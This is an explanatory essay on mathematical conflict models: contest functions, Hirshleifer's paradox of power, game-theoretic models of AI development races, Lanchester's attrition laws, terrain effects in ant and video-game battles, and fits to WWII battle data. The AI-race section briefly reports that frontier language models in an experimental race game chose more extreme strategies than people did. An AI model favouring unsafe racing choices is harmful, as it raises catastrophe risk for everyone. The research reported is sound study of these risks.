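A small edge in skill can have a much larger effect in the difference form than in the ratio form. If both sides value the prize at 100 and one is 10% more effective, that side commits about 14 units, its opponent commits nothing, and it wins 65% of the time, against 52% in the ratio form. If the prize is worth 90 instead, neither side commits anything and the edge in skill makes no difference. Results this sensitive to the size of the prize are hard to use for prediction unless someone has measured k.

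The ratio form can also allow peace if each side has a head start (Yu's bonus that does not depend on spending). With m = 1 and equal skill, peace is stable when each head start is worth at least a quarter of the prize.

### The paradox of power

In the examples above, each side keeps the money it doesn't spend on fighting. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) considered sides that divide their resources between production and conflict. He argued that poorer contenders have reason to devote a larger share to conflict, and so often narrow the gap with richer ones. He thought this helped explain why political systems redistribute income from the rich to the poor.

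In a simple version of the model, both sides commit the same amount to fighting, however unequal their resources. The sides have resources R1 and R2, commit F1 and F2 to fighting, and produce one unit of output from each unit they hold back. They then fight with equal skill over their combined output, I = R1 + R2 − F1 − F2. Side 1 does best when F1 = m × p2 × I, and side 2 when F2 = m × p1 × I. If F1 were larger than F2, side 1's chance of winning, p1, would be larger than side 2's, p2, but the two conditions would then make F1 smaller than F2. The same contradiction arises if F2 is larger, so F1 and F2 must be equal.

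With means of 100 and 300 and a decisiveness of 1, each side commits 100 units to fighting, which is everything the poorer side has and a third of what the richer side has. The richer side uses the rest to produce 200 units, and each side ends up with 100 on average, so the threefold gap disappears. The poorer side gives up little by not producing, because most of what it can win comes from its rival's production.

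Under Hirshleifer's condition, the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when decisiveness, m, is high enough. In this version, the two sides' incomes are equal as long as the richer side has no more than 1 + 2/m times the poorer side's means. Beyond that ratio, the poorer side has nothing more to commit. For means of 100 and 300, the limit is reached at m = 1. At m = 2, the richer side fights with 129 units and takes 62% of the output, so the income gap is still much narrower than the initial 3 to 1 gap in means. It becomes wider than 3 to 1 only when m exceeds about 3.4.

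This argument holds only if the poor side can seize some of the rich side's output. A poor country that can't seize anything from its rich neighbour has no such reason to put everything into its army.

### Models of races to develop AI

In several models of AI development, competitors choose how much safety to give up instead of how much money to spend. Taking fewer precautions lets them go faster but risks a disaster that harms everyone.

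*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins for certain. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. In this model, enmity between teams increases the danger, and information about capabilities can too. With two teams, capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, and each team considering the other's success as bad as a disaster, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

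A certain win for the side with the higher score is the difference form with unlimited decisiveness, as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) points out. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), replaced the certain win with a logistic curve. Races in which no side knew any capabilities, even its own, were still at least as safe as races in which each side knew only its own (private knowledge). Whether public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge depended on decisiveness, m. In the paper's main example, it was more dangerous only when m was above about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 in the score wins 65% of races.

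When capabilities are public, the danger is that closely matched rivals each cut safety to gain a tiny lead, which chance makes less valuable. When they are private, the danger is that teams that know they are weak take risks, and chance lets those teams win more often. The warning against sharing information about capabilities therefore depends heavily on the assumed contest function.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a more decisive race is usually more dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states can only pause or race towards superintelligence, and each state's chance of winning is a logistic function of the capability gap between them. Pausing can serve both states' interests if losing control would be harmful enough compared with the benefit of winning. When the technology is more uncertain, pausing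 can serve both even if losing control would be less harmful, because neither state can be confident of winning the race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn about a technology over time and decide when to deploy it. The state that deploys the more capable version gets the first chance to win, and a coin toss decides if the versions are equally capable. This rule is neither the ratio nor the difference form. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard may gamble on a version it poorly understands when enmity is high and it is not far behind. The race can then become safer when the laggard catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with public information, close races are the most dangerous. The contest function alone does not explain the difference, because Stafford and colleagues' states can also wait and learn. A smooth contest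 function would change how much a laggard gains by gambling, so their result might not hold at every level of decisiveness.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applied the difference form to the dates on which AI companies reach a goal. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three competing companies take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, extends the race to 69 months and reduces the risk to 6%. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%.

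These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, then chose a decisiveness that would make companies race at that speed. In the fitted model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Halving the decisiveness gives a 29-month race and a 49% risk, and doubling it gives a 15-month race and an 81% risk.

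A ratio form in arrival times, with an exponent of about 1.35, would fit the same 18-month race. In a 69-month race, however, arriving one month early would raise a company's odds against each rival by 2%, compared with 8% in Gan's version. Companies would still gain from racing, but they would be less tempted to break an agreement, so a slow common pace would be easier to maintain.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) tested their conclusions on several kinds of competition. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the technology advances. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would take it if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

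The main example divides profits by the difference form. With the settings in one illustration, the upper limit on the technology is 1.0 if profits are split evenly whatever the firms do, 3.5 if the contest parameter is 1, and 4.7 if it is 2. Similar limits apply when firms compete by cutting production costs, and the proof also covers a ratio form once both firms have some technology. The assumption about information matters more than the form, because if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain.

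### Costs, mistakes and overspending

The ratio form still predicts that a 10% edge wins 52% of the time if each extra unit costs more than the last, because two sides facing the same costs still spend equal amounts. The difference form's prediction that one side spends nothing is less robust. Hirshleifer noted that rising costs could lead both sides to spend, because the first few units might be cheap enough for the weaker side to buy.

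In the ratio form, the sides do not need to know their effectiveness precisely. If both believed that side 1 was 50% more effective when the true figure was 10%, each would spend 24.0% of the prize instead of 24.9%. In the difference form, a mistake of that size can change whether a side fights at all.

The assumption that people calculate correctly is harder to defend. In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts. If both sides overspend by half, the ratio form still gives a side with a 10% edge in skill a 52% chance of winning, but the two sides' combined spending rises from 50% to 75% of the prize. If only the less skilled side overspends by half, the more skilled side's chance falls to 42%. Ordinary differences in how eagerly people compete can therefore outweigh that edge. Anyone who infers decisiveness from spending will also overestimate it, because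 people who overspend by half when m = 1 spend as much as people who play correctly when m = 1.5.

In experiments on AI races, players can also react to their opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a company advances 1 step each round if it chooses safe development and 1.5 steps if it chooses unsafe development. The race lasts at least five rounds and ends at random after that. The leader takes the whole prize, but unsafe choices increase a company's own risk of losing everything.

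When people played a game of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Increasing the maximum risk of losing everything had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect. Frontier language models chose more extreme strategies than people did and varied less. The leader always wins the prize in this game, so the experiments show how players behave when decisiveness is unlimited. Players might take fewer risks if someone with a small lead could still lose.

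## Lanchester's equations: the linear law, the square law and the cases between

Once both sides have committed their forces, Lanchester's equations describe how those forces shrink during the fight. Let A and B be the numbers of units still fighting on each side, and let a and b be their effectiveness, meaning how many enemies each unit destroys in a given time. If every unit can aim at an enemy whenever it is ready to fire, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

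dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, finds the winner without working out how the battle unfolds in time. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides then gives

aA² − bB² = constant.

Under the square law, the two sides' fighting strengths are aA² and bB², and the difference between them never changes. If aA² is larger at the start, it is still larger at the end, so B's side runs out of units first. A's side is left with √(A² − (b/a)B²) units.

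In the earlier example, A's 100 units are each 10% more effective than B's 300. B wins with 281 units left, losing 19 while destroying all 100 of A's.

The linear law applies when both sides fire into an area without aiming at individuals. A shell is then more likely to hit something when more enemies are in the area, so losses depend on both numbers:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB.

The product AB cancels when we divide, leaving a dA = b dB, so aA − bB stays constant. B now loses 1.1 units for each unit A loses, throughout the battle. B still wins in the example, but loses 110 units instead of 19.

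Hand-to-hand fighting also leads to the linear law. If each soldier fights one opponent while the others wait for a place, both sides' loss rates are proportional to the number of fighting pairs, which again cancels when one rate is divided by the other. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* calls the two cases the First and Second Linear Laws.

### How quickly a unit finds its next target

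Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015) argue in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft* that whether the linear or square law applies depends on how fast a unit acquires new targets, and that range matters only indirectly. The square law applies when another target is always ready, while the linear law, in its AB form, applies when targets become harder to hit or find as fewer remain. The age of the weapons doesn't determine which law applies, although Lanchester called the two sets of conditions ancient and modern.

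Fowler (1995), in *De Physica Belli*, gives two sets of conditions for the AB form. In one, units fire into an area without seeing the effect, and the enemy's survivors spread out to cover the same ground. In the other, units aim at individual enemies who are few or hard to find. Modern riflemen hunting scattered snipers could therefore follow the linear law. Shelling could follow the square law if the survivors closed up as their numbers fell, because each shell would then be as likely to hit someone as before.

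A side can sometimes choose the law it fights under. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each worth sixteen riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both fire into areas, the gunners win and 25 of them survive. Suppose instead that the riflemen lose half their men advancing to a range where everyone can aim at individuals. The remaining 600 have a fighting strength of 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000. They still win, with about 447 men left.

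### The attrition order

Stanescu and colleagues use a general law that includes both cases:

dA/dt = −bA^(2−n)B and dB/dt = −aB^(2−n)A.

The same steps as before show that aAⁿ − bBⁿ stays constant. The exponent n, called the attrition order, is 1 for the linear law and 2 for the square law. Setting the two fighting strengths equal gives A's break-even ratio, (a/b)^(1/n). The middle row below uses n = 1.56, which Stanescu and colleagues found worked best on average for simulated StarCraft battles.

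| Attrition order | Effectiveness needed to match three times the numbers | Extra opponents that a 10% edge offsets | B's survivors, from 300 against A's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 10% | 190 |
| 1.56 | 5.6 times | 6% | 260 |
| 2 | 9 times | 5% | 281 |

In a more flexible version, which MacKay takes from Jerome Bracken's work on the Ardennes campaign, a side's rate of loss is proportional to the enemy's number raised to a power p times its own number raised to a power q. The order is then 1 + p − q. Both powers are 0 for fighting along a front of fixed width, where losses are constant, and 1 for area fire. Both cases therefore have order 1, although the battles run at different speeds. If extra units mainly give the enemy more to hit, q is larger than p and the order falls below 1.

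### The value of concentration

Suppose 1,000 units meet 1,000 equally effective enemies under the square law. If all of them fight at once, the two sides wipe each other out. If the enemy arrives in two groups of 500, one after the other, the undivided force destroys the first group and has about 866 units left, because 1,000² − 500² ≈ 866². It then destroys the second group and has about 707 left. The divided enemy loses because its first group faces twice its own number while the second does no damage.

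Under the linear law, dividing a force in this way is no disadvantage. The 1,000 units lose 500 in each fight and finish with none, as they would in a single battle.

Lanchester drew the rule for successive fights as a right-angled triangle. An army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it fights one after the other, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join first, their 70,000 have almost twice the fighting strength of the 50,000 and win with about 49,000 left. He applied the same reasoning to the Royal Navy. If it had to keep its battle fleet in two equal halves, too far apart to help each other, it would need about 40% more ships to be as secure as a united fleet against an enemy that could attack each half with its full strength.

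MacKay shows more generally that splitting a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its fighting strength by N. B's 300 units have a fighting strength of 90,000 against A's 11,000, so A needs to catch them in nine groups of about 33. A would then win with about 30 units left, but with eight groups it would still lose. Equal skill would give a dead heat at nine groups, so A's 10% edge in skill matters here only because manoeuvre has already cancelled almost all of B's advantage in numbers.

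### Adding chance

The equations treat losses as a smooth flow, and Lanchester warned that a law based on averages does not hold rigidly when numbers are small. The simplest repair is to make each kill random while keeping the same average rates. Under the square law, the next unit to fall belongs to B's side with probability aA / (aA + bB). If P(A, B) is the chance that A's side wins from the current numbers, then

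P(A, B) = [aA × P(A, B − 1) + bB × P(A − 1, B)] / (aA + bB),

where P(A, 0) = 1 and P(0, B) = 0. Starting from these end points, we can work back to a battle of any size.

Under the square law, one unit fighting two equal ones at once has a 1/3 chance of making the first kill. If it does, it has an even chance against the survivor, so it wins with probability 1/6. If it instead fights the two in successive duels, it has an even chance in each and wins both with probability 1/4. Against three opponents, its chances are 1/24 under the square law and 1/8 in successive duels. If the single unit is 10% more effective than each opponent, these rise to about 5% and 14%.

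At a general attrition order, the chance that B's side suffers the next loss is

aA^(n−1) / (aA^(n−1) + bB^(n−1)),

which is the ratio form with a decisiveness of n − 1. A battle is therefore a chain of small contests, each of which changes the resources for the next. In duels the decisiveness of each small contest is 0, so larger numbers don't help a side to win the next duel, but they let it lose more duels before it is beaten.

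Mathematicians know the square-law version as the OK Corral problem. According to *On death processes and urn models* (2011), Wolfgang Stadje derived several of its limiting distributions before other researchers, apparently unaware of his work, studied how many gunmen survive. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) simplifies the derivations for an exactly solvable version with discrete steps.

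A different description of the same random fight explains why larger battles are more predictable. Each side has its own countdown to losing its last unit. While A's side has k units, the time until it loses the next one is exponentially distributed with an average of ak, and for B's side the average is bk. The side whose countdown lasts longer wins. Each order of losses has the same probability as in the recursion, though the countdown does not measure the real length of the battle.

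A's whole countdown lasts aA(A + 1)/2 on average, nearly proportional to its fighting strength, aA². It varies around that average by about 12% for a force of 100 and 1.2% for a force of 10,000. In successive duels, every wait has the same average, so the countdown is a sum of A similar random results. This is exactly the earlier model, in which every unit's result counts towards its side's total.

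The table gives the chance of winning for a side with 10% more units and equal skill.

| Forces | Linear law, as duels | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 59% | 65% |
| 110 against 100 | 76% | 88% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 99% | 99.99% |

No single value of decisiveness, m, fits a whole column. For two nearly equal forces of about N units each, the win curve is as steep as the ratio form with m at about 1.1√N in duels and 2√N under the square law. With 100 units a side, m is about 11 in duels and 20 under the square law. As forces grow, a side's lead must grow with the square root of their size to keep its odds the same. The formula halfway between the ratio and difference forms in Hwang's family behaves the same way.

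An outnumbered side is also much less likely to win when kills are random than under the ratio form with m = 1, which gave side A a 27% chance. If 10 units with a 10% edge fight 30, they win about one battle in 700 when it is fought as duels, and less than one in 500,000 under the square law.

### Luck that affects a whole side

Upsets between large armies need luck that affects a whole side at once, like bad weather. We can add it by multiplying the relative effectiveness a/b by a random factor once, before the battle, and then applying Lanchester's equations without any further chance. If the logarithm of that factor follows a logistic distribution centred on zero with scale s, A's odds of winning are

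[(a/b) × (A/B)ⁿ]^(1/s).

This is the ratio form, with decisiveness m = n/s.

In this formula, the break-even ratio for a given edge in effectiveness depends only on the attrition order, not on luck. Decisiveness depends on both the attrition order and luck. With the same amount of luck, a contest is twice as decisive under the square law as under the linear law.

For the decisiveness m to be 1, luck would have to vary so much that one standard deviation of it multiplied relative effectiveness by about 6 under the linear law and by 38 under the square law. If one standard deviation multiplies it by only 1.5, m is about 4.5 under the linear law and 9 under the square law. Side A's chance of beating three times its numbers is then about 1% under the linear law and one in 12,000 under the square law.

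### What the equations assume

The basic equations assume that all the units on one side are identical, so they don't directly fit an army with both infantry and tanks. MacKay shows that if the enemy spreads its fire evenly over all the units, the right calculation uses their actual number and their average effectiveness. If a tank is, say, 30 times as effective as a soldier, then 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks are 1,020 units with an average effectiveness of about 1.57, and the force is equivalent to 1,277 soldiers. A common mistake is to count each tank as 30 soldiers and then square the total, which treats the force as 1,600 soldiers.

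On their own, the 20 tanks would be worth only 110 soldiers. They add 277 to this army because the infantry draw most of the fire that would otherwise hit them. Lanchester's own rule for mixed forces adds only the 110, so it misses this benefit. (Both calculations treat a tank as no harder to destroy than a soldier, and real tanks would be worth more.)

Whether we count soldiers or platoons matters less. MacKay finds that regrouping does not change the winner as long as it does not change how well the troops fight. Sometimes grouping does affect how well they fight. Fowler describes a Soviet doctrine under which the three tanks of a platoon all fired at one target their leader chose, while NATO tanks picked targets individually. The Soviet unit was in effect the platoon, and its effectiveness was not simply that of three separate tanks.

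The equations also assume constant rates. Fowler notes that combat comes in bursts, so a force that fights for one hour a day has a much lower daily loss rate than its hourly rate suggests. These pauses make the battle longer for both sides but don't change who wins. But if one side tires or runs short of ammunition sooner, a/b changes during the battle, and the starting numbers no longer determine who wins. The equations also require every unit to have enemies within range, which it may not on narrow ground. Other variants cover ambushes, in which only one side can aim, and exchanges of missile salvos.

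The basic model doesn't include reinforcements. Under the square law, units that arrive late are worth less than they would be if present from the start, as with the two groups of 500. In the worst case, they arrive after the enemy has destroyed the first force, so the sizes of the two forces must be squared separately.

The equations also leave out retreat, although Fowler notes that battles rarely end with one side's complete destruction. Osipov supposed that a side gives up after losing about 20% of its men, but the translators say analysts now know that this kind of rule is inadmissible. If both sides gave up at the same percentage, the predicted winner would not change, because the side with the greater fighting strength loses a smaller share of its units throughout the battle.

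Unequal tolerance for losses can reverse the result. Suppose A will fight to the last unit, but B withdraws after losing 15 of its 300 units, or 5%. Under the square law, B reaches that limit while A still has 45 of its 100 units, so A holds the field. Under the linear law, B's losses mount much faster, so A would still have about 45 units left even if B withdrew only after losing 20%.

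## Terrain and crowding: when a larger force cannot all fight at once

The square law gives B's 300 units an overwhelming advantage over A's 100 because all 300 can attack at once. On a bridge or in a tunnel, only the units at the front can fight while the rest wait to replace them, so A's losses depend on the width of the front, not the size of B's army.

In the extreme case, a battle consists entirely of one-to-one fights and follows the linear law. According to *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge wrote equations for this case in 1993.

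### A front of fixed width

Most ground is somewhere between a tunnel and an open plain. Suppose that at most w units on each side can fight at a time, and that a reserve steps forward whenever one of them falls. Then

dA/dt = −b × (the smaller of B and w) and dB/dt = −a × (the smaller of A and w).

If the front is 50 units wide and A's units are 10% more effective, as before, each side fights with 50 units while both have reserves. In this phase, A loses 50 units and destroys 55. A then has no reserves left, so its line thins while B's stays at full width, and A's last 50 units destroy only about 28 more. B wins with about 217 units left.

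| Width of the front | B's losses in destroying A | Effectiveness A would need for an even fight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 3.0 times B's |
| 20 | 99 | 3.2 times |
| 50 | 83 | 3.7 times |
| 100 | 55 | 5 times |
| 200 | 28 | 8 times |
| 300 or more | 19 | 9 times |

If the front is no wider than the smaller force, the two sides are evenly matched when

a(A − w/2) = b(B − w/2).

This is the linear law with w/2, half the width of the front, subtracted from each side's numbers, because each side's last w units fight without reserves.

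A loses at every width. A 10% edge offsets at most 10% more opponents, even in a tunnel, so narrow ground helps a slightly better side much less than it helps a far better one. But B loses more units winning on narrow ground. If B would withdraw after losing 60 units, a fifth of its force, A could force it to withdraw on a front of 50 and have about 45 units left. On a front of 100, A could destroy only 55 before it was wiped out.

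Ground that restricts only the larger side helps the smaller side more. Suppose B has to come out of a narrow pass 18 units at a time, and all 100 of A's units can shoot at the exit. A then wins with about 22 units left. With equal skill, A could win only if the pass let out no more than 17 units at a time, so A's 10% edge in skill lets it win at a pass about two units wider.

### Crowding in the open

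The square law may not hold even on open ground. The modeller Joshua Epstein objected that Lanchester's equations do not account for the limits crowding imposes. Under the square law, the number of units A loses for each unit B loses rises in proportion to B's numerical advantage, however large that advantage becomes.

In *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003) argue that this is especially unlikely for animals that grapple with each other. Two ants may kill an opponent more easily than one, but a tenth attacker may add very little. In their model, a side's killing rate levels off as its numerical advantage grows. If the rate reaches half its maximum when a side outnumbers its enemy 3 to 1, a side facing three times its numbers needs to be five times as effective to match them, instead of the nine times required by the square law.

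Their other change concerns defence. A rifleman's accuracy protects him only indirectly, by killing enemies before they can shoot him. In close combat, strength and skill also help a fighter survive. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons represent this with an exponent λ, which is 1 if fighting ability only helps to kill and 2 if it protects just as much. The effectiveness needed for an even fight is then

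(B/A)^(n/λ),

where n is the attrition order. With λ = 2, matching three times the numbers takes three times the effectiveness under the square law and only 1.7 times under the linear law. A fighter who is 10% better at both attack and defence can therefore offset 21% more opponents in duels.

### Age of Empires and ants

Franks and Partridge predicted that open ground would favour numbers and complex ground would favour strong individuals. Lymbery, Webber and Didham tested this prediction in a video game and then with live ants (*Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, 2023).

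The game was Age of Empires II, in which players can build maps and place armies on them. A few strong infantry units, called Teutonic Knights, fought growing numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. *Ant warfare* (2023), the researchers' own account of the work, reports that the Knights could beat at most 50 Swordsmen on featureless ground. On a map where water funnelled the attackers between barriers, nine Knights beat up to 70.

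If there were also nine Knights in the open, and the break-even points were roughly 50 Swordsmen in the open and 70 with barriers, the barriers raised the Knights' break-even ratio from 5.6 to 7.8 Swordsmen per Knight. For units of fixed effectiveness, the attrition order therefore fell by about a sixth. If the square law held in the open, the order fell from 2 to about 1.7, and the barriers helped the Knights as much as doubling their effectiveness would have. A complete change to the linear law would have allowed the nine Knights to match about 280 Swordsmen. However, Swordsmen have to stand next to a Knight to hit it, so crowding probably kept the order below 2 even in the open.

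For the live test, Lymbery and colleagues put 20 Australian meat ants against up to 200 Argentine ants. Meat ants are much larger and always win single fights against Argentine ants. Some of the battles took place in bare plastic containers, and others in the same containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips. (The researchers' dataset (2023) includes ten filmed trials.)

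This is good evidence that terrain affects the losses of strong, outnumbered fighters, but weaker evidence that the attrition order changed. The strips could have kept the ants apart for longer, which would reduce deaths on both sides in a trial of limited length even if the order stayed the same. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing both sides' losses at several ratios of numbers.

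The game avoids this problem because one side wins outright, but its units follow scripts. Scripted Swordsmen keep walking into the gap between the barriers, while a human commander might wait outside or look for another way in. The game therefore tests how the barriers affect an army that attacks anyway. Other scripted fights also suggest that duels reward strength. In *Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels*, Fea, Boisseau and colleagues (2020) found that a stronger agent's advantage in the strategy game StarCraft II shrank as more rivals joined a free-for-all.

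### Few large workers or many small ones

Lymbery and colleagues set strength and number separately, but an ant colony can't, because both depend on the same food supply. A colony that raises larger workers raises fewer of them. Suppose a worker's effectiveness is proportional to its body mass. If a colony halves its workers' mass and doubles their number, its fighting strength stays the same under the linear law and doubles under the square law. If greater mass also protects a worker as much as it helps it kill, the colony with larger workers is stronger in duels.

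In *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, Wills and Suarez (2013) staged fights between fire-ant colonies of equal total mass but different worker sizes, in open arenas and in tubes. Colonies with fewer, larger workers suffered greater losses in the open than in tubes, because several small ants could attack each large one at a time. The type of arena made no significant difference to the losses of colonies with many small workers. Wills and Suarez also trapped foraging fire ants in the field and found more large workers below ground than above it, although the total numbers were similar.

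The same reasoning might explain why many invasive ants are smaller than native ones and do well on disturbed land, where people have cleared the undergrowth. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons point out that many pressures besides fighting affect worker size. They make a similar objection to a 2000 study by Terrence McGlynn, in which small ants did better at food sources in the open than in confined spaces. An ant's size may affect how easily it finds food in a narrow space, even without any fighting.

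### Do animals follow the square law in the open?

Direct counts of deaths mostly contradict the square law, even where nothing stops animals from attacking together. In the first such test, *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law* (2005), Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams counted deaths in fights between fire ants at different numerical ratios. They found that a group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size, as the linear law predicts.

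In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022) staged 27 battles between termite colonies in small dishes. Each battle started with 40 termites against 10, 25 against 25 or 10 against 40. The larger group had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts.

Videos of the termites also showed a mechanism, different from Lanchester's, that can give the larger side a disproportionate advantage: each termite killed more effectively when nestmates were nearby. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons had suggested that this could happen if one animal holds or distracts an opponent while another attacks it. This cooperation helps from the first death, whereas under the square law the larger side's advantage builds up as the smaller side loses fighters. Comparing the first deaths with the final totals can therefore help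 separate the two explanations.

The evidence from other animals is less direct. In 2002, Michael Wilson and colleagues studied how quickly chimpanzees moved towards a fight and found that group size mattered. They did not check whether a lower attrition order would fit as well, so Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons did not count the result as support for the square law specifically.

Černý, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish*, recorded 485 encounters in which one fish or group drove away another of a different species. The linear law had some support, but a model that used only body size did better than either law. At least 389 of the encounters were one-on-one. Both laws predict that the better fighter wins in these, so only the remaining encounters could help distinguish the laws. Černý and colleagues criticise some earlier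 animal studies for trying to test the linear law using only one-on-one fights.

The fish also weren't killing each other. Animals often judge who would win and withdraw before anyone dies, and Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons note that some are less likely to attack when heavily outnumbered. A larger group can then win a dispute through its numbers without any attrition. Records of who retreated show which side was more intimidating or cared more about the prize, and the exponent that best fits them may differ from the exponent for deaths.

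### Choosing the ground

If terrain changes the attrition order, a side can gain by choosing where to fight. A side outnumbered three to one that moves the battle from open ground to a place where only duels are possible gains as much as if it had tripled the effectiveness of each of its units. More generally, reducing the attrition order from n1 to n2 has the same effect as multiplying each unit's effectiveness by (B/A)^(n1 − n2), so the gain increases with how badly the side is outnumbered.

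A skilled side sometimes does better on open ground than on narrow ground. Suppose 100 fighters are each twice as effective as their opponents. Against 140, they win with 14 survivors in the open and 30 in duels. Against 120, they do better in the open, where 53 survive, than in duels, where 40 do. When they are only slightly outnumbered, they gain more by attacking together than they lose by letting the enemy do the same.

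Concealment can change the rule for one side alone. In a model that Seymour Deitchman published in 1962, ambushers aim at enemies they can see, while the enemies fire blindly into the area where the ambushers are hiding. In an example from *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, ten ambushers face 100 enemies, and each ambusher initially kills 100 times as fast as each enemy does. Under the square law the fight would be a draw, but here the ambushers win with five survivors, because blind fire hits less often as fewer ambushers remain.

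Choosing the ground helps a smaller force only if the larger one has to fight there. At Thermopylae in 480 BCE, a small Greek force held a coastal pass against a huge Persian army until the Persians found a path around it.

Some ants may offset an enemy's greater numbers without moving the fight elsewhere. Franks and Partridge argued that army ants attack in a mass, which is the better tactic for the larger side under the square law. Slave-making ants raid the nests of other species, where they are usually outnumbered. Many release chemicals that, according to Franks and Partridge, break up the defence and turn the battle into a series of duels.

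The experiments support the claim that confined ground makes individual strength more valuable. They are consistent with the further claim that skilled fighters win by choosing such ground, but they don't test it, because the researchers chose the ground. The slave-makers' chemicals and the large fire ants underground also fit the further claim, but both could have other explanations. A direct test would let the stronger side choose between open and confined ground at different odds, and measure how much the choice reduced its losses.

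A termite nest is confined ground, but it does not always protect the colony. Schoning and Moffett (2007), in *Driver Ants Invading a termite nest*, describe a raid in Nigeria in which driver ants, a kind of army ant that mostly hunts above ground, carried off several hundred thousand termites from one colony. Such raids seem to be rare, possibly because the nests are hard to enter, but Schoning and Moffett also suggest that the two species need different habitats and that the ants' bodies are poorly suited to the task.

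## Tests against recorded battles and wars

In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel published one of the first tests of the square law on a real battle, the American invasion of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. About 21,500 Japanese soldiers held the island and fought almost to the last man. The Americans landed 54,000 troops, then 19,000 more within a week, and recorded their casualties every day. Engel chose one killing rate for each side and calculated how many Americans should still have been fighting on each day, and his results were close to the recorded numbers.

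In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, Stymfal (2022) fitted several laws to the same data. The scores below are R², here the squared correlation between the calculated and recorded numbers of Americans, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Law | What a side's losses depend on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Square | The enemy's numbers | 0.994 |
| Linear | Both sides' numbers | 0.903 |
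| Logarithmic | Its own numbers | 0.941 |
| Best exponents | The enemy's numbers to the power 1.05 | 0.995 |

A wide range of other exponents also scored above 0.99, so this result is not strong support for the square law. Because nobody recorded the Japanese losses day by day, each model had to match the Japanese numbers only at the start and the end. A model can do that with one of its two free rates and match the total American losses with the other. That leaves only the spread of American losses over the 36 days as a test.

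The scores are also inflated, because every model includes the American reinforcements, which caused the largest changes in troop numbers. By my calculation from the same daily figures, a rule that the Americans lost 580 men every day, their actual average, regardless of the numbers on either side, would score 0.91, slightly more than the linear law. Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, also reports the objection that Engel tested the law on the data he had used to set its rates.

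The choice of law also changes how skilled the defenders appear. With Engel's rates, each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American, so the garrison would have been an even match for about 49,000 Americans. In Stymfal's best linear fit, the two sides were almost equally effective, and the garrison could have matched only about 22,000. (Effectiveness here includes the benefit of caves and bunkers.)

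### Daily records from the Ardennes and Kursk

A better test needs daily figures for both sides. Analysts obtained them for two Second World War battles, the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944–45 and the Battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces in 1943. They fitted Bracken's flexible law to these figures, with the enemy's numbers raised to the power p and a side's own numbers to the power q.

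For the Ardennes campaign, the best fit depended on the method. Bracken used ten days of the campaign and found that the linear law fitted best. Ronald Fricker used the whole campaign and got the best fit with p = 0 and q = 3, an attrition order of −2, which would mean that adding troops makes a side weaker. Dean Hartley also used the whole campaign but favoured a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws.

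*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) summarises the results for Kursk. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and guns into one measure of strength. For daily losses, the square, linear and logarithmic laws all had an R² of about 0.1 at Kursk and about 0.3 in the Ardennes. Daily losses are much harder to match than the number of survivors at Iwo Jima.

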